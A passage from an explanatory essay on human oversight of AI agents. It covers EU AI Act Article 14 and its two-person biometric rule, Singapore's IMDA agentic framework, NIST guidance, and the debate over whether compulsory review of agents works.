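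Most of the protection therefore has to come from other safeguards. One is a hard limit on what the agent can do. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in IMDA's framework, gives its payroll agent a new authorisation each month that lists the records it may use and the maximum bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits before it happens, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. For the arrest, the safeguards might include a rule that officers need evidence besides the camera match, and a quick way for the arrested person to challenge it. Dayos leaves the work in its top tier to people, and that option deserves serious consideration whenever the missed errors would be intolerable.

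When a task's features would place it in different tiers, the most serious feature should usually determine the tier. A task with a small chance of an irreversible disaster belongs in the third or fourth tier even if its average run is harmless. The most obvious source of expert time for these reviews is the time saved by no longer having people read low-risk runs.

### What official rules require

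Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). The kettle shop's agent would probably fall outside this category.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "duly monitor its operation", stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, decide not to use it, and stop the system.

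The article mostly requires that oversight be possible. It doesn't require a person to read every step, or even to approve every decision. The article doesn't mention agents, but it arguably requires their steps to be visible, because a person can hardly monitor an agent's operation or detect anomalies in it without some access to those steps. How many steps a person must look at depends on what is "appropriate and proportionate".

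Remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd from a distance, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the reason is that an incorrect match has serious consequences. The same text allows both people to come from one organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The rule requires review of the match, not of the steps that produced it.

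The rule also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats two-person verification as disproportionate. Lawmakers can therefore waive the Act's strictest review requirement where a mistake may do the most harm, since a false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

None of this yet applies to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, set new dates because technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that falls under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their designs change significantly, but systems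 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Singapore's framework is more specific about agents. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June. It advises companies to require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, and unusual behaviour such as opening a database outside the agent's usual work. Users may add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. The framework's examples of irreversible actions are permanent deletion, payments and sending communications. Taken literally, this would require a person to approve every message the kettle agent sends, although elsewhere the framework gives a payment above a set amount as an example of a critical step.

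IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear, without long logs. That advice is open to some doubt, because the volunteers who judged an agent's requests approved fewer unsafe ones when they could also see the full log and the user's instructions. A good summary might work as well as the log, but someone has to make sure it includes the step that matters. IMDA recommends examining the whole workflow, including reasoning and tool calls, when companies test agents before release. It also recommends regular audits afterwards, which cover the agent's steps too.

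The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance and is not a regulator. In an April presentation, NIST (2026) listed its work on agents, which covers ways to identify them and authorise their actions, international standards, and research on evaluation. NIST is also preparing security controls for AI that aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The proposed uses include single agents and groups of agents.

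NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that CAISI, which is part of NIST, sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft about automated testing of language models. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices as voluntary. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an earlier request for information asked companies about human supervision and escalation rules. That request did not require companies to adopt either.

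| Official text | Status in December 2026 | Review of steps | Review of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but not yet applicable to high-risk systems | No duty to read every step; people must be able to monitor the system | No general duty; two people must confirm a remote biometric match, with exemptions |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance | Recommended in testing and audits | Approval recommended before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |
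| NIST's work on agents | Voluntary guidance, drafts and research | Not required | Not required |

### The dispute over compulsory review

Supporters of compulsory review start from the harm to third parties that companies leave out of their own calculations. The EU's two-person rule follows this reasoning, since a false match may seriously harm the person wrongly identified while the security firm loses little. Supporters can also point out that a reviewer who can say no gives the affected person someone to appeal to. Testing before release can't fully replace review, because an agent that chooses its own steps can fail in more ways than its developers can list.

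That last argument comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who nevertheless sharply criticize how companies and governments rely on human oversight. They argue that having an overseer doesn't make oversight reliable, and that official frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but rarely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. They cite Green, another critic of oversight policies, on both points. They also object that the burden falls almost entirely on users, although developers and the companies that deploy agents control the interface, the workload and the training.

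The experiments on approval fatigue and the evidence of lost skills give this criticism considerable weight. Practitioners interviewed in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI governance, also say that oversight doesn't solve every problem and depends on the overseer's training and authority. According to the article, how closely the overseer followed instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. A weak reviewer could then be blamed for an error that was almost impossible to see in the log.

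The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to support human oversight properly, and they don't propose removing it. The main disagreement is about what happens when a law requires human review but doesn't require the reviewers to be effective. Suppose clerks at a benefits office make a serious mistake in 1% of cases and an agent does so in 2%. If reviewers catch 60% of the agent's mistakes, replacing the clerks lowers the error rate to 0.8%. If they catch 14%, it rises to about 1.7%. In the second case, an office that would never have used the agent without reviewers harms more people than it did with clerks, even though its records show that a person approved every case.

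Compulsory review can therefore do damage, as critics say, but only if it makes organisations more willing to use agents or to drop better checks. If the office was going to bring in the agent anyway, even the weak reviewers would reduce its errors from 2% to 1.7%, though this might not be worth the cost. Nobody seems to have measured how often a review requirement changes the decision to deploy, so it is hard to say which case is more common.

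A duty to show that review works would answer much of the objection. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that two people signed, but estimating how many mistakes they would catch requires an experiment, for example one with planted errors. IMDA suggests cheaper but more ambiguous signals, such as how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

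Experiments are expensive, so regulators could reasonably require them only for a narrow set of actions. The EU's biometric rule is roughly the right model, because it gives reviewers one specific question, specifies the competence they need and bars action until they finish. But it relies on two separate checks being better than one, and two people who compare the same blurred image with the same photograph may well make the same mistake. A test with known false matches would show how often they do.
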